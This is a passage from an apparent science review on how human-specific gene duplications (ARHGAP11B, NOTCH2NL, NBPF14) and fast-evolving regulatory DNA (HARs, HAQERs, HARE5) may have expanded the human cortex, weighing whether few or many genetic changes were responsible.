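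However, estimates of output per cell disagree. Yang proposes that one human apical radial glial cell and its outer radial glial descendant together make 60 to 90 neurons, compared with 8 or 9 from a mouse cell, but the table implies about 530 per human founder. Both figures could be right if the founders keep doubling for about three more rounds after the first neurons appear, in which case some of the human increase may have happened during those rounds.

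Compounding makes a single large change plausible, but it is equally consistent with many small ones. Twenty changes that each raised the number of progenitors by 3.5 per cent would together also double it. A few changes could therefore have been enough, but compounding does not make them more likely than many.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula gives the number of neurons produced, but the figures of 8 and 16 billion are for adults, and many neurons die before adulthood. If both species produced the same number but one lost a third of them and the other a sixth, adults of the second species would have 25 per cent more.

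It also assumes that each progenitor yields a fixed number of neurons. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, stress that a larger pool of apical progenitors will not expand the cortex unless intermediate progenitors and outer radial glia also increase. Some genes found only in humans enlarge one of these two groups without the other, so a single such gene might not produce the whole doubling. Cortical neurons also don't all come from the same progenitors. Yang argues that human cortical radial glia make none of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, so the progenitors that do make them would have to increase as well.

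A cortex with twice as many columns needs about twice the surface area, and it has to fold to fit inside a skull small enough for birth. Folding depends partly on where progenitors are. In ferrets, whose cortex is folded, intermediate progenitors and outer radial glia are denser in some areas than in others, according to *An essential role of SVZ progenitors in cortical folding in gyrencephalic mammals*, whereas in smooth-brained rodents they are spread almost evenly. The extra neurons also need glia, blood vessels and a lot of energy. Some of these may adjust automatically as the brain grows, and others may have needed separate genetic changes, which would add to the total even if one mutation had started the process.

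### Why outer radial glia are not a human invention

Outer radial glia occur in other mammals as well as humans, although Hansen and colleagues suggested that their appearance may have been a critical advance in the evolution of the human cortex. Macaques also have an outer subventricular zone, and Fietz and colleagues found outer radial glia in ferrets, which are separated from humans by 97 million years of evolution. Lewitus and colleagues could not reproduce the neuron count of any species they studied, including the opossum, a marsupial, without some outer radial glia. They concluded that the cells date back at least to the common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals.

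The abundance of outer radial glia does not track brain size closely either. About half of the progenitors that have left the ventricle are outer radial glia in both humans and ferrets, according to *The Ferret as a Model System for Neocortex Development and Evolution*. By Yang's count, a ferret has 40 million cortical neurons, about 1/400 of the human number. Marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, may have about as many outer radial glia for their size as species with folded brains.

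A long period of neuron production does not explain the difference by itself either. *Neocortex neurogenesis and maturation in the African greater cane rat* reports that the cane rat, a rodent with a far smaller brain than a macaque's, produces cortical neurons for 70 days. Macaques produce them for about 67 days.

Humans do differ in the number of progenitors at work and how many times they divide. Lewitus and colleagues modelled neuron production in humans, gorillas, orangutans, baboons, macaques and capuchin monkeys, using the same mixture of division patterns for every species and varying only the number of founders and the length of neuron production. The model predicted each species' neuron count to within 5 per cent. They chose the mixture to fit the counts, and the ape inputs are estimates, so the model shows only that human progenitors need not behave in a new way. Fetal chimpanzee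 tissue is very hard to obtain, and without it nobody can check directly whether chimpanzee outer radial glia divide as often as human ones.

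## Genes that were duplicated only in the human line

The extra progenitors in the human cortex could come from small changes to old genes, or from new genes that keep progenitors dividing. Humans have new genes of this kind, which arose when segmental duplications copied parts of older genes after the split from chimpanzees. They are a good test of the few-changes view because experimenters can add them to animals that lack them or disable them in human tissue.

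### How part of a gene becomes a new one

A gene consists of exons, the stretches that end up in the instructions for a protein, separated by stretches called introns. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, then splices the RNA by cutting out the introns and joining the exons.

*Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (Saccone, Brancato and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible outcomes of gene duplication. The extra copy may stop working and become a pseudogene, the two copies may divide the old function between them, or the extra copy may gain a new function while the original keeps the old one. Many duplications copy only the front part of a gene. The copy's protein is shorter, but the copy can still be active in the same cells as its parent because much of the DNA that controls a gene lies near its start. The shorter protein may attach to the same partners as the full one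 without having the same effect on them, so it can interfere with the full protein as soon as the duplication occurs. One example is SRGAP2C, which slows the maturation of synapses.

Older sequencing methods missed many of these genes because they read DNA in pieces of about 150 letters. In *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) report that two copies of the gene NOTCH2NL are 99.7 per cent identical, or about one difference every 330 letters. Most short pieces therefore fit either copy equally well, and software tends to merge the two. Cells also sometimes overwrite the differences through gene conversion, in which they repair one copy using the other as a template.

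As a result, most studies linking DNA variants to human traits have left out these regions. Even the standard human reference genome has a stretch of nearly 2.5 million letters around one NOTCH2NL copy in an orientation that Real and colleagues found in no other human chromosome. This orientation is either a rare variant or an assembly error.

### ARHGAP11B: a duplication and one letter

ARHGAP11B is the most thoroughly tested of these genes. It arose about five million years ago, when a duplication copied the first 8 of the 12 exons of ARHGAP11A, a gene that most cells use. According to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, the copy in its original form probably had no effect on the cortex, since it did not make progenitors multiply when researchers tested it.

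The gene's present function depends on a later change of one C to a G. Heide and Huttner (2020), in *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models*, explain that the G creates a new splice site, so the cell removes 55 more letters from the RNA. Cells read RNA three letters at a time, and 55 is not a multiple of three, so the cell groups all the later letters differently. The protein therefore ends in 47 amino acids that ARHGAP11A does not have. It also loses part of the region ARHGAP11A uses to regulate its usual targets, and no longer regulates them. Specifying the duplication and the substitution together would take fewer than 150 bits.

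ARHGAP11A works in the cell's nucleus, but ARHGAP11B works in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. There it increases the breakdown of the amino acid glutamine, and this enlarges the pool of progenitors, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*.

The first experiments added ARHGAP11B to mouse embryos. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification* reports that two days later a larger share of cells were intermediate progenitors, and that some of the normally smooth brains developed folds. In ferrets, whose cortex already has many outer radial glia, the gene increased those cells instead. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) also reports a longer period of neuron production and more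 upper-layer neurons.

In both experiments, the gene was expressed at much higher levels than in human tissue. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, avoided this by giving marmosets the gene with its own human control sequence. The fetuses made about as much of the protein as human fetuses do, and only in progenitors. By day 101 of a roughly 150-day pregnancy, their cortex was larger than normal and had folds, with more outer radial glia and upper-layer neurons. The team studied only fetuses because it could not predict how the animals would behave after birth or whether they would suffer. It is therefore unknown whether the extra growth would have lasted or affected learning.

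The only evidence about behaviour comes from mice. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues, 2022) describes a line of mice that makes the protein at natural levels. As adults, these mice have a larger cortex, more upper-layer neurons and greater cognitive abilities than ordinary mice. This supports a link between the gene and cognition, though an improvement in mice is weak evidence about the abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees.

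Fischer and colleagues then tested the gene in chimpanzee organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. After about 50 days, they used an electric pulse to put ARHGAP11B into the apical progenitors. A fluorescent protein marked the treated cells and their descendants. The table compares the marked cells with those in control organoids. Each group had 4 to 11 organoids.

| Days after adding the gene | Type of cell | Change in its share of the marked cells |
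|---|---|---|
| 2 | Intermediate progenitors | Doubled, a rise of about 10 percentage points |
| 4 | Outer radial glia | Almost doubled, again by about 10 points |
| 4 | Deep-layer neurons | Fell |
| 10 | Outer radial glia | Tripled |
| 10 | All neurons | Fell by about 10 points |
| 15 | Upper-layer neurons | Rose |

One would expect the early fall in neurons if progenitors made more progenitors first and neurons later. But the team measured cell proportions over two weeks, so the results do not show how many neurons a whole cortex would gain.

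Fischer and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in human organoids, blocking ARHGAP11B with a shortened form of ARHGAP11A that replaces it in the mitochondria but does not perform its function. The share of intermediate progenitors fell by half, to the chimpanzee level. The same treatment had no effect on chimpanzee organoids, which lack ARHGAP11B, so the blocker was probably not simply toxic to the cells.

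The team also tried to delete ARHGAP11B, but it is so similar to ARHGAP11A that they had to disable both genes and then restore one or both. They obtained one usable colony from each of two human cell lines, out of more than 70 colonies of edited cells. Organoids with only ARHGAP11A restored had fewer outer radial glia than those with both genes restored, while ARHGAP11A made no such difference.

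Fischer and colleagues conclude that ARHGAP11B is necessary and sufficient for the human level of these progenitors. I would put less weight on "sufficient", because they added the gene with a control sequence that keeps it always on. The match between human and chimpanzee levels also depends on one cell line from each species, and levels can differ between humans. The evidence that human tissue needs the gene is stronger, because it comes from the blocker, the deletion and an earlier experiment with the same blocker on fetal human tissue.

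Some people lack a copy of ARHGAP11B. *Rho GTPase Regulators and Effectors in Autism Spectrum Disorders* cites a study that found a loss in 8 of 1,257 autistic patients, two of whom had also lost part of another gene strongly linked to autism. Comparing the cortical size of such people with that of relatives who have both copies would test the gene's effect in a complete human brain.

### NOTCH2NL: keeping progenitors from maturing

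Notch is a receptor on the surface of a progenitor. When a protein called Delta on a neighbouring cell binds to it, the progenitor tends to remain a progenitor. Delta on the progenitor's own surface can also bind to Notch, but this blocks the signal. NOTCH2NL proteins interfere with this blocking, so Notch stays more active and the cell renews itself for longer before its descendants become neurons.

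The NOTCH2NL gene family began with a duplication of about 70,000 base pairs that contained the first four exons of the gene NOTCH2. Part of an intron became a fifth exon. Humans have three working versions, NOTCH2NLA, NOTCH2NLB and NOTCH2NLC, whose proteins differ by only a few amino acids. A fourth copy is probably a pseudogene.

Two teams, led by Ian Fiddes and Ikuo Suzuki, published the main experiments in 2018. Both added NOTCH2NLB to mouse cortex and found more apical radial glia but no increase in the progenitors beyond the ventricle. A mouse experiment with NOTCH2NLA had the reverse result. The two proteins are nearly the same, so the disagreement may come from differences in method, such as the dose or the age of the embryos. Lancaster describes a test in which human progenitors without NOTCH2NL turned into neurons too early.

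Some people are born with a deletion or an extra copy of 1q21, a part of chromosome 1 that contains NOTCH2NL genes. The long, nearly identical blocks of DNA there make such errors more likely. Lancaster reports small heads in 72 per cent of people with the deletion and large heads in 42 per cent of people with the duplication, though doctors are more likely to find these changes in people who already have medical problems. These opposite effects suggest that the number of gene copies matters, but other genes in the same stretch could contribute.

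These cases also give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Doctors commonly call a head small when its circumference is at least two standard deviations below average. In an adult, that means a circumference about 5 per cent smaller and a volume about 15 per cent smaller. A chimpanzee's brain is about 68 per cent smaller than a human's. Deleting one copy of the whole stretch therefore reduces brain size considerably, but by much less than the difference between the species.

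### What the 2026 study of NOTCH2NL changed

Using complete ape genomes, Real and colleagues found 26 duplications of genes in this family in other apes. The family tree suggests that gorillas, humans, and the shared line of chimpanzees and bonobos each gained copies separately. Until recently, it seemed that the family might have begun with one unusual duplication in the human line, and Lancaster's review described a single non-functional version in other apes.

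Unlike the copies in other apes, the human copies have lost four letters from the fifth exon, and a stable protein appears to require this loss. As with ARHGAP11B, the duplicated gene became useful only after a second, small change. Duplications in this part of the genome were common among apes, so the rarer event was probably the deletion in a copy that happened to be active in the right cells.

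Real and colleagues estimate that the human copies arose about 4.9 million years ago and began to diverge from one another about 3 million years ago (range 2.2 to 3.7 million). Egyes and Gokhman (2026) note in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* that this timing roughly matches the first increases in braincase size in human ancestors. If the dates are right, the genes predate the split from Neanderthals. But gene conversion makes two copies more alike, so a date may reflect the last time one copy overwrote another. Gene conversion may also make old, shared duplications look separate.

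The same study compared 70 human chromosomes and found eleven arrangements of the region. Every chromosome had NOTCH2NLA, but only 46 of 69 had NOTCH2NLB, usually because a version of NOTCH2NLA had replaced it. If chromosomes are paired at random, about one person in nine has no copy of NOTCH2NLB. These people presumably have ordinary brains, so NOTCH2NLB cannot be essential by itself. The extra NOTCH2NLA probably takes its place, so the number of working copies may matter more than which ones a person has.

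### NBPF14 and the need for a partner

If NOTCH2NLB enlarges only the pool of apical progenitors, something else must move their descendants outwards. Eşiyok and colleagues investigated NBPF14 as a candidate, a neighbouring human-specific gene that is also active in apical radial glia.

Researchers used a robot to inject RNA from NOTCH2NLB, NBPF14 or both into single progenitors in slices of mouse cortex, and counted the descendants of each. Control cells had an average of 1.34 descendants after one day and 2.16 after two. NOTCH2NLB increased both averages, but NBPF14 increased neither. NBPF14 instead tilted the plane of division, so that more daughter cells detached from the ventricle. One day after injection with NBPF14, 43 per cent of the descendants were still attached, compared with 66 per cent in controls. In mouse tissue and chimpanzee organoids, NBPF14 also led to more outer radial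 glia, and the two genes together increased the outer progenitors without using up the apical ones.

The two genes plausibly cooperate, but some of the results are weak. After two days, mouse cells with both genes no longer had significantly more descendants than controls. In chimpanzee organoids, the combination raised the share of apical progenitors in mitosis but not the number still cycling near the ventricle, perhaps because more of their daughter cells had left. Neither mice nor chimpanzees have these genes, so the experiments show the effect of adding them, not what a human cortex would lose without them.

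### Other candidates and wider searches

CROCCP2 is a partial copy of a gene for the root of the primary cilium, a small sensory projection on the cell's surface. Van Heurck and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding CROCCP2 to mouse cortex and human organoids shortened the time the cilia functioned and increased the number of progenitors away from the ventricle, while reducing it in human tissue had the opposite effect. Ju and colleagues reported in 2016 that TBC1D3 had similar effects in mice, including cortical folding, and that reducing it in slices of human fetal cortex led to fewer outer radial glia. However, TBC1D3 had already begun to multiply in the ancestors of apes, so its presence does not distinguish humans from chimpanzees, though the number of copies might.

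Systematic searches suggest that there are many more candidates. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* cites more than 60 human-specific segmental duplications found with older methods that do not read the DNA sequence. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* narrowed the search to genes especially active in fetal progenitors, and Yang puts the number of these human-specific genes at more than 20. In 2025, Soto and colleagues used the first complete human genome to identify 213 gene families with human-specific members, and tested several of the genes in zebrafish. One of these genes, GPR89B, enlarged the fish's brain.

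These searches favour the genes that are easiest to imagine as causes. Researchers first test genes that are active in progenitors for effects on those cells, so genes that act later, or in blood vessels or glia, get less attention.

### From a larger mouse cortex to a larger human one

A gene that enlarges a mouse's cortex did not necessarily enlarge the human one, because many genetic changes can enlarge a cortex and only some of them occurred in human evolution. Yang lists five kinds of genetically altered mice in which changes to old genes produced abnormal folds, so folding in a mouse is not rare and does not point to a human-specific cause. Changes to old genes can also have large effects in people. In thanatophoric dysplasia, a fatal form of dwarfism, mutations that keep a growth-factor receptor switched on cause the temporal and occipital lobes to overgrow before birth.

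A gene's effect also depends on the species that receives it. ARHGAP11B mainly increased intermediate progenitors in mice and outer radial glia in ferrets, which suggests that it amplifies whichever progenitors the animal already has in abundance. Chimpanzee cells are therefore a much better test than mouse cells, but they lack the other changes that human ancestors had acquired by the time the gene spread. Removing the gene from modern human tissue is also an imperfect test, because later changes may have come to depend on it, so the harm from losing it could exceed the benefit it originally brought.

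The effects reported for individual genes also add up to more than the difference they are meant to explain. If ARHGAP11B accounts for the whole difference in progenitors between human and chimpanzee organoids, there is none left for NOTCH2NL, NBPF14 or CROCCP2 to explain. The genes' effects may overlap, the genes may act at different stages, or the experiments may exaggerate each effect. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* supports some dependence between genes, since it reports that a new human gene works together with one that arose earlier in apes.

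ARHGAP11B also fits adult anatomy poorly. It increases upper-layer neurons in every species studied, which should have changed the proportions of cell types, but those proportions are the same in humans and other great apes. NOTCH2NL fits better if it acts early enough to add whole columns.

Yang argues that old signals mattered more than new genes, partly because the chimpanzee has nearly five times as many cortical neurons as a macaque without any human-specific gene. New human genes are therefore not needed to build a large primate cortex, but they may still have had a large effect in the human line, because evolution may have reached a similar result by different routes. The ape lineage also gained new genes, including copies of TBC1D3. The human increase was also faster. The number of cortical neurons doubled more than twice over perhaps 20 million years as it rose from a macaque-like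 to a chimpanzee-like level, while most of the last doubling, in the human line, seems to have happened in the past two or three million. Stronger selection on old genes could explain the faster pace, but so could a few new genes with large effects. Yang accepts that new genes may be important and asks for more experiments that remove them.

By that standard, three genes or gene families found only in humans have good causal support: ARHGAP11B, the NOTCH2NL family and CROCCP2. Adding them increases progenitors, and removing or blocking them in human tissue reduces progenitors or makes them mature too early. NBPF14 has support only from experiments that add it, and TBC1D3 is not unique to humans.

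No experiment has measured how much any of these genes adds to the final number of neurons, but the 1q21 deletions allow a rough guess. If losing one copy of the stretch reduces brain volume by 15 per cent, and losing the second copy reduced what remained by the same proportion, then a brain with both copies would be about 40 per cent larger than a brain with neither. The true figure could be lower, because some of this effect must come from old genes in the stretch that chimpanzees also have, or higher, because some patients' heads are smaller than the cut-off. Even so, 40 per cent is far less than the threefold difference between the species. The three genes could together account for a large part of the extra neurons, but current evidence does not support the claim that one of them produced most of the increase.

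## Changes in the DNA that switches genes on and off

New human genes probably cause only part of the extra growth of the cortex, and chimpanzees share most of the other genes that control progenitors. Much of the remaining difference may come from when, where and how strongly cells use these shared genes.

### Why regulation became the main suspect

In 1975, Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson compiled the available protein comparisons and found that the average human protein was more than 99 per cent identical to its chimpanzee counterpart. They argued that this difference was too small to explain the differences in anatomy and behaviour, and that changes in gene regulation must matter more. They also thought that relatively few regulatory changes might be enough, a position close to the few-changes view.

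King and Wilson's emphasis on regulation has held up well. *Young transposable elements rewired gene regulatory networks* reports that more than 2,500 genes differ in activity between human and chimpanzee progenitors of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Their argument that the two species' proteins are too similar to explain the differences between them has held up less well. Most proteins do differ between the species, and a single-letter DNA change gave the ARHGAP11B protein a new function, so a high average similarity does not rule out important protein changes. A better reason to suspect regulation is that a change in an enhancer can affect one tissue without affecting others. King and Wilson had no regulatory DNA sequences to test whether a few changes were enough.

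An enhancer works through transcription factors, proteins that bind to specific short DNA sequences. When they bind, the DNA forms a loop that brings the enhancer to the start of the gene it controls, which may be hundreds of thousands of letters away. Changing one letter can create or destroy a binding site, or alter how tightly a protein binds.

### Finding the regions that changed fastest

To find human accelerated regions, or HARs, researchers align the genomes of many vertebrates or mammals and pick out stretches that hardly differ even between distant species. These stretches probably have a function, because selection has removed nearly every change to them. Researchers then estimate how many changes the human line should have accumulated in each stretch since the split from chimpanzees, and keep those where the actual number is far higher.

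*Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA* reports that HAR1, the most extreme case, has 18 human changes where researchers would expect 0.27, while the chimpanzee and chicken versions differ at only two letters. If changes fell at random at the expected rate, the chance of 18 or more would be less than one in 10²⁵.

Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025) report about 3,000 known human accelerated regions (HARs), averaging about 260 letters each, in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. About 96 per cent of HARs do not code for protein, and almost half appear to be enhancers. Together, HARs therefore contain about 780,000 letters, or 0.03 per cent of the genome. Gadye, in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, describes HARs as a big portion of the 1 per cent difference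 between the two genomes. This cannot be right, because even if every letter in every HAR had changed, HARs would account for only about 2 per cent of the 35 million single-letter differences.

Requiring earlier conservation excludes enhancers that arose from DNA with no previous function. Human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs) do not have to meet this requirement. To find them, researchers reconstruct the genome of the common ancestor and look for 500-letter stretches with at least 29 human changes, compared with an average of about three.

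The list depends heavily on which genomes are compared. The first contained 1,581 HAQERs, and a later one, based on more complete genomes, contained 3,268. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, found that both lists wrongly included some variants carried by one person as differences between species. Using 20 complete genome copies from humans and other apes, they reduced the list to 1,596 regions covering about 1.7 million DNA letters. They had no complete African genomes, so the new list may still include some variants that not all humans share.

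Luo and colleagues also applied the method to other apes and found 2,517 quickly evolved regions on the chimpanzee line. Chimpanzees have more of these regions than humans do, so the number of regions alone cannot explain a difference in cognition.

Humans have also lost regulatory DNA. Researchers find human-specific deletions by looking for sequences that chimpanzees and other animals share but humans lack. HARs are old elements that changed in the human line, and HAQERs may be new elements, whereas deletions remove old ones. A deletion can even raise a gene's activity if the lost sequence had reduced it. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes a case in which losing binding sites for the protein SOX5 made the gene CBLN2 more active in the prefrontal cortex. Mice with one of the human enhancers formed denser synapses there. However, chimpanzees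 and bonobos have the same deletion, so it cannot explain how humans differ from them.

### How much of the fast change was useful

Selection is only one reason a region might change quickly. Luo and colleagues found that HAQERs lie in places where DNA mutates unusually often, such as short repeats and segmental duplications. HARs mutate at the normal rate.

Another cause is biased gene conversion. When a parent makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes exchange pieces, and the cell repairs places where the two copies differ. The repair favours G and C over A and T, so a new G or C reaches slightly more than half of the offspring even if it has no benefit. Over many generations the effect resembles selection. All 18 human changes in HAR1 replaced an A or T with a G or C, the pattern biased gene conversion produces.

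Dennis Kostka and colleagues estimated in 2012 that biased gene conversion alone best explained 19 per cent of the HARs then known. In another 55 per cent, changes had accumulated faster than neutral change would allow, which suggests selection. In the rest, selection may have stopped protecting the old sequence. If the 55 per cent share holds for the current list, selection shaped about 1,600 HARs, counting those active anywhere in the body.

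Luo and colleagues found further evidence of selection by comparing fixed changes with variants that only some people carry, a method geneticists also use for proteins. Both HARs and HAQERs had a higher proportion of fixed changes than randomly chosen regions.

Selection and biased gene conversion can also act on the same region. Abeykoon, Dzikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development*, identified 107 HAQERs that gained at least 17 CG pairs per thousand letters. Dense CG pairs tend to make DNA accessible to the cell's machinery. The team found that biased gene conversion contributed to these gains, and that selection also seems to have favoured new CG pairs. Biased gene conversion could therefore create an enhancer that was useless at first, and a change that spread without selection could still affect the brain.

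### HARE5, from mice to chimpanzee cells

HARE5 is the most thoroughly studied HAR. Boyd, Skove and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Chimpanzee Differences in a FZD8 Enhancer Alter Cell-Cycle Dynamics*, found it by searching for HARs likely to act as enhancers in the developing cortex. It is 1,219 letters long and lies about 308,000 letters from FZD8, the gene for a receptor for Wnt proteins, which stimulate progenitors to multiply. Since the split, HARE5 has gained ten changes on the human line, at least one of which still varies among people, and six on the chimpanzee line.

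The team began with reporter tests, which attach an enhancer to a gene whose product is easy to see. In mouse embryos, human HARE5 switched on its reporter strongly by day 10, when the chimpanzee version was still weak. By day 11.5 the difference had narrowed. In a more sensitive test at day 12.5, the human version produced 10 to 30 times as much reporter RNA, but this ratio is approximate because the two versions drove different fluorescent proteins. HARE5 also touched the start of Fzd8 (the mouse version of the gene) in mouse cortex but not in liver, which is good evidence that it controls this gene.

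Boyd and colleagues then gave mice an extra copy of Fzd8 under the control of either human or chimpanzee HARE5. With the human version, progenitors completed a cell cycle in about 9.2 hours instead of 12. Shortly before birth, the upper surface of the cortex was 12 per cent larger and neurons in the middle layers were 14 per cent denser. The chimpanzee version did not change the length of the cell cycle.

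A 12 per cent gain is much less than the faster cycle would produce if it lasted. In the 60 hours between day 10 and day 12.5, progenitors with a 12-hour cycle can divide five times and those with a 9.2-hour cycle about six and a half times. If every division doubled the pool, the faster cycle would produce nearly three times as many cells as the slower one. Either the faster cycle lasted only briefly or many of the extra cells stopped dividing early.

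According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, the experiment also did not control for where the added DNA landed in the genome, which can affect how active a gene is. The mice had their own Fzd8 genes as well as the new one.

Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, avoided both problems by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version. These mice also had a larger cortex and more neurons, but the effect on size was smaller. The first submission reported about 6 per cent more cortical area and 12.5 to 21.9 per cent more neurons, according to Nature's *Peer Review File* (2025). One referee put the size increase at only 2 to 3 per cent and objected to how the team had counted neurons. After a recount, the difference in newborn mice was no longer significant and the team dropped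 that result, but three-week-old mice still had a higher density of neurons. The Debrief reported a 6.5 per cent increase in brain size when the study came out.

Four human DNA letters accounted for the stronger enhancer, and each raised its activity. One referee noted that selection may have favoured each change separately. The team also edited human and chimpanzee cells. Putting the chimpanzee letters into human cells reduced Wnt signalling, and fewer radial glia were dividing in 30-day organoids.

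The proposed mechanism has two stages. At first, human HARE5 raises the activity of FZD8, which strengthens Wnt signalling and keeps radial glia making more radial glia. Later, the same progenitors produce more neurons, although the main Wnt pathway no longer differs. Referees had found the original account of this second stage hard to follow because it combined a more active receptor with weaker signalling. New experiments settled the first stage, but the cause of the later switch is still uncertain. The team suggests it may depend on which other signals the cells receive.

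In The Molecular Ecologist's *This is your brain on Human accelerated regulatory enhancer (HARE5)* (2015), Boyd said that evolutionary biologists ultimately care about behaviour, and that it was unknown how these mutations affected it. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by recording brain activity in adult mice. Activity in different cortical regions was less correlated in mice with human HARE5, which might mean that the regions had become more specialised or that the connections between them were weaker. They found no change in the number of synapses, and it is unclear whether the mice learn any better.

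### HAR1984 and HAR123

Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, found a similar effect from another enhancer, HAR1984. Chimpanzee organoids with the human version contained more progenitors and neurons, and human organoids with the chimpanzee version contained fewer. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex with some folds, whereas HARE5 mainly enlarged the cortex sideways, so the two enhancers are probably not redundant.

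HAR1984 forms loops with two genes, ETV5 and TRA2B, and these contacts are much weaker in chimpanzee, macaque and mouse cells. The ETV5 protein binds to human HAR1984 and regulates its activity. This feedback could turn a small change in DNA into a larger change in gene activity, though not necessarily into a large effect on the brain.

Tan and colleagues studied HAR123, a 442-letter enhancer about 170 million years old that differs at nine letters between humans and chimpanzees. Human stem cells without HAR123 were poor at becoming neural progenitors. Mice without it had trouble adapting to changed rules, and parts of their hippocampus had an altered ratio of neurons to support cells. Deleting an enhancer removes all its functions, including those it already had in the common ancestor. The nine differences matter for human evolution only if the human and chimpanzee versions work differently,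 which these deletions don't test.

When the team put the chimpanzee version into human stem cells, it restored most of the lost ability to form progenitors. More cells than usual remained at early stages, and the ratio of neurons to support cells was somewhat different than with the human version, though Tan and colleagues call these differences subtle. They also swapped the few amino acids that differ in HAR53, a HAR in the protein-coding part of the same gene, and found no notable effect on how neural progenitors formed.

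### Why reporter tests can mislead

Most evidence about HARs comes from reporter tests, which are much faster than editing a genome. *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers* describes testing the human and chimpanzee versions of 17 HAR enhancers in mouse embryos. Five showed signs of a difference between the species. Two of the human versions were active in a larger part of the brain than the chimpanzee versions, and two others had lost activity in part of the brain or limb. Human changes to enhancers therefore don't all increase growth.

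A reporter test can miss a real difference if it uses the wrong cells. In human stem cells, the chimpanzee and human versions of HAR123 were equally active. In mouse embryos, the human version was active in the forebrain in five of nine embryos and the chimpanzee version in one of ten, although these samples are too small to be sure of the difference. The result also depends on timing, since the HARE5 difference was large on day 10 and much smaller a day and a half later.

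Reporter tests can also exaggerate an enhancer's effect. They remove the enhancer from its normal surroundings, where other enhancers may drive the same gene, and they measure how strongly it can activate a gene rather than how much the animal needs it. The human version of HARE5 produced 10 to 30 times as much reporter RNA, but in its natural place it enlarged the mouse cortex by perhaps 6 per cent.

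### Testing many regions in their natural place

CRISPR interference helps with this problem. Researchers use a disabled DNA-cutting protein to silence a chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it, then see which genes become less active. *Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons* (2025) used this method on HARs in human and chimpanzee neurons. Marenco, Pozzolini and colleagues (2026), in *So Fragile, So Human*, report that some HARs regulated genes in only one species. Editing also linked one human variant to higher activity of the gene SOCS2 and to longer neurites, the projections that later become a neuron's input and output fibres. According to Gadye, chimpanzee neurons in the dish grew only one or two neurites, but grew more after the team added human HARs.

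Abeykoon and colleagues used the same method on HAQERs. Only 50 of 1,581 were accessible in their cultures of human fetal cortex cells, and silencing 26 of these reduced the activity of nearby genes. That is a high success rate among the accessible regions, but it covers less than 2% of all HAQERs. The test also shows only that a region is active in human cells, not that the human changes made it active, and 22 of the 50 were accessible in macaque cells too.

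Outer radial glia also differ between the species in which regulatory DNA is accessible. Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, isolated these cells from human, chimpanzee and gorilla organoids. Of about 225,000 DNA regions they could compare, 599 were at least 2.8 times as accessible in human cells as in either chimpanzee or gorilla cells, and were also accessible in human fetal tissue. Because the study had two samples per species, some of these are probably false positives. The regions contact 589 genes, many of them involved in cell shape and connections. The activity of 939 genes differed at least twofold between human and chimpanzee outer radial glia.

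A region can become more accessible because its own DNA changed or because the cell makes more of a transcription factor that binds there. One change to a transcription factor can therefore alter hundreds of regions, so these regions should not be counted as hundreds of separate evolutionary changes. Researchers can separate the two causes in hybrid human-chimpanzee cells, where both genomes are exposed to the same transcription factors. Most of the 599 regions are not HARs. HARs were about twice as common among the 599 as expected by chance, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

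### What the sizes of the effects suggest

The effect of HARE5 gives a rough estimate of how many similar changes it would take to double the size of the cortex. If each change enlarged the cortex by 6 per cent and the effects multiplied, it would take twelve, and at 2.5 per cent each it would take 28. Both estimates are too high to fit the idea of a single decisive mutation, and much lower than the thousands possible under the many-changes view. They assume that a human fetus would respond as a mouse does.

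Most altered enhancers must enlarge the cortex much less than HARE5 does. If five in 17 of the roughly 1,500 HARs that act as enhancers have changed their activity, about 440 are altered, and 440 successive increases of 6 per cent would make the cortex more than a hundred billion times larger. Most altered enhancers presumably act in other tissues, have far smaller effects or reduce growth. HARE5 is probably stronger than average, because Boyd and colleagues chose it partly for its strong activity in the developing cortex.

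Researchers who study these regions tend to think many changes were involved. Debra Silver, who led the HARE5 work, told SciTechDaily that the effects are subtle because her team is studying just four changes in one enhancer. Craig Lowe, whose laboratory identified HAQERs, said in a Duke University release (reprinted by Lab Manager as *Human Evolution Wasn’t Just the Sheet Music, but How It Was Played*) that the large human brain probably came from many small changes over time rather than one mutation. The number of regions makes this view reasonable, but nobody has measured how much most of them affect the brain.

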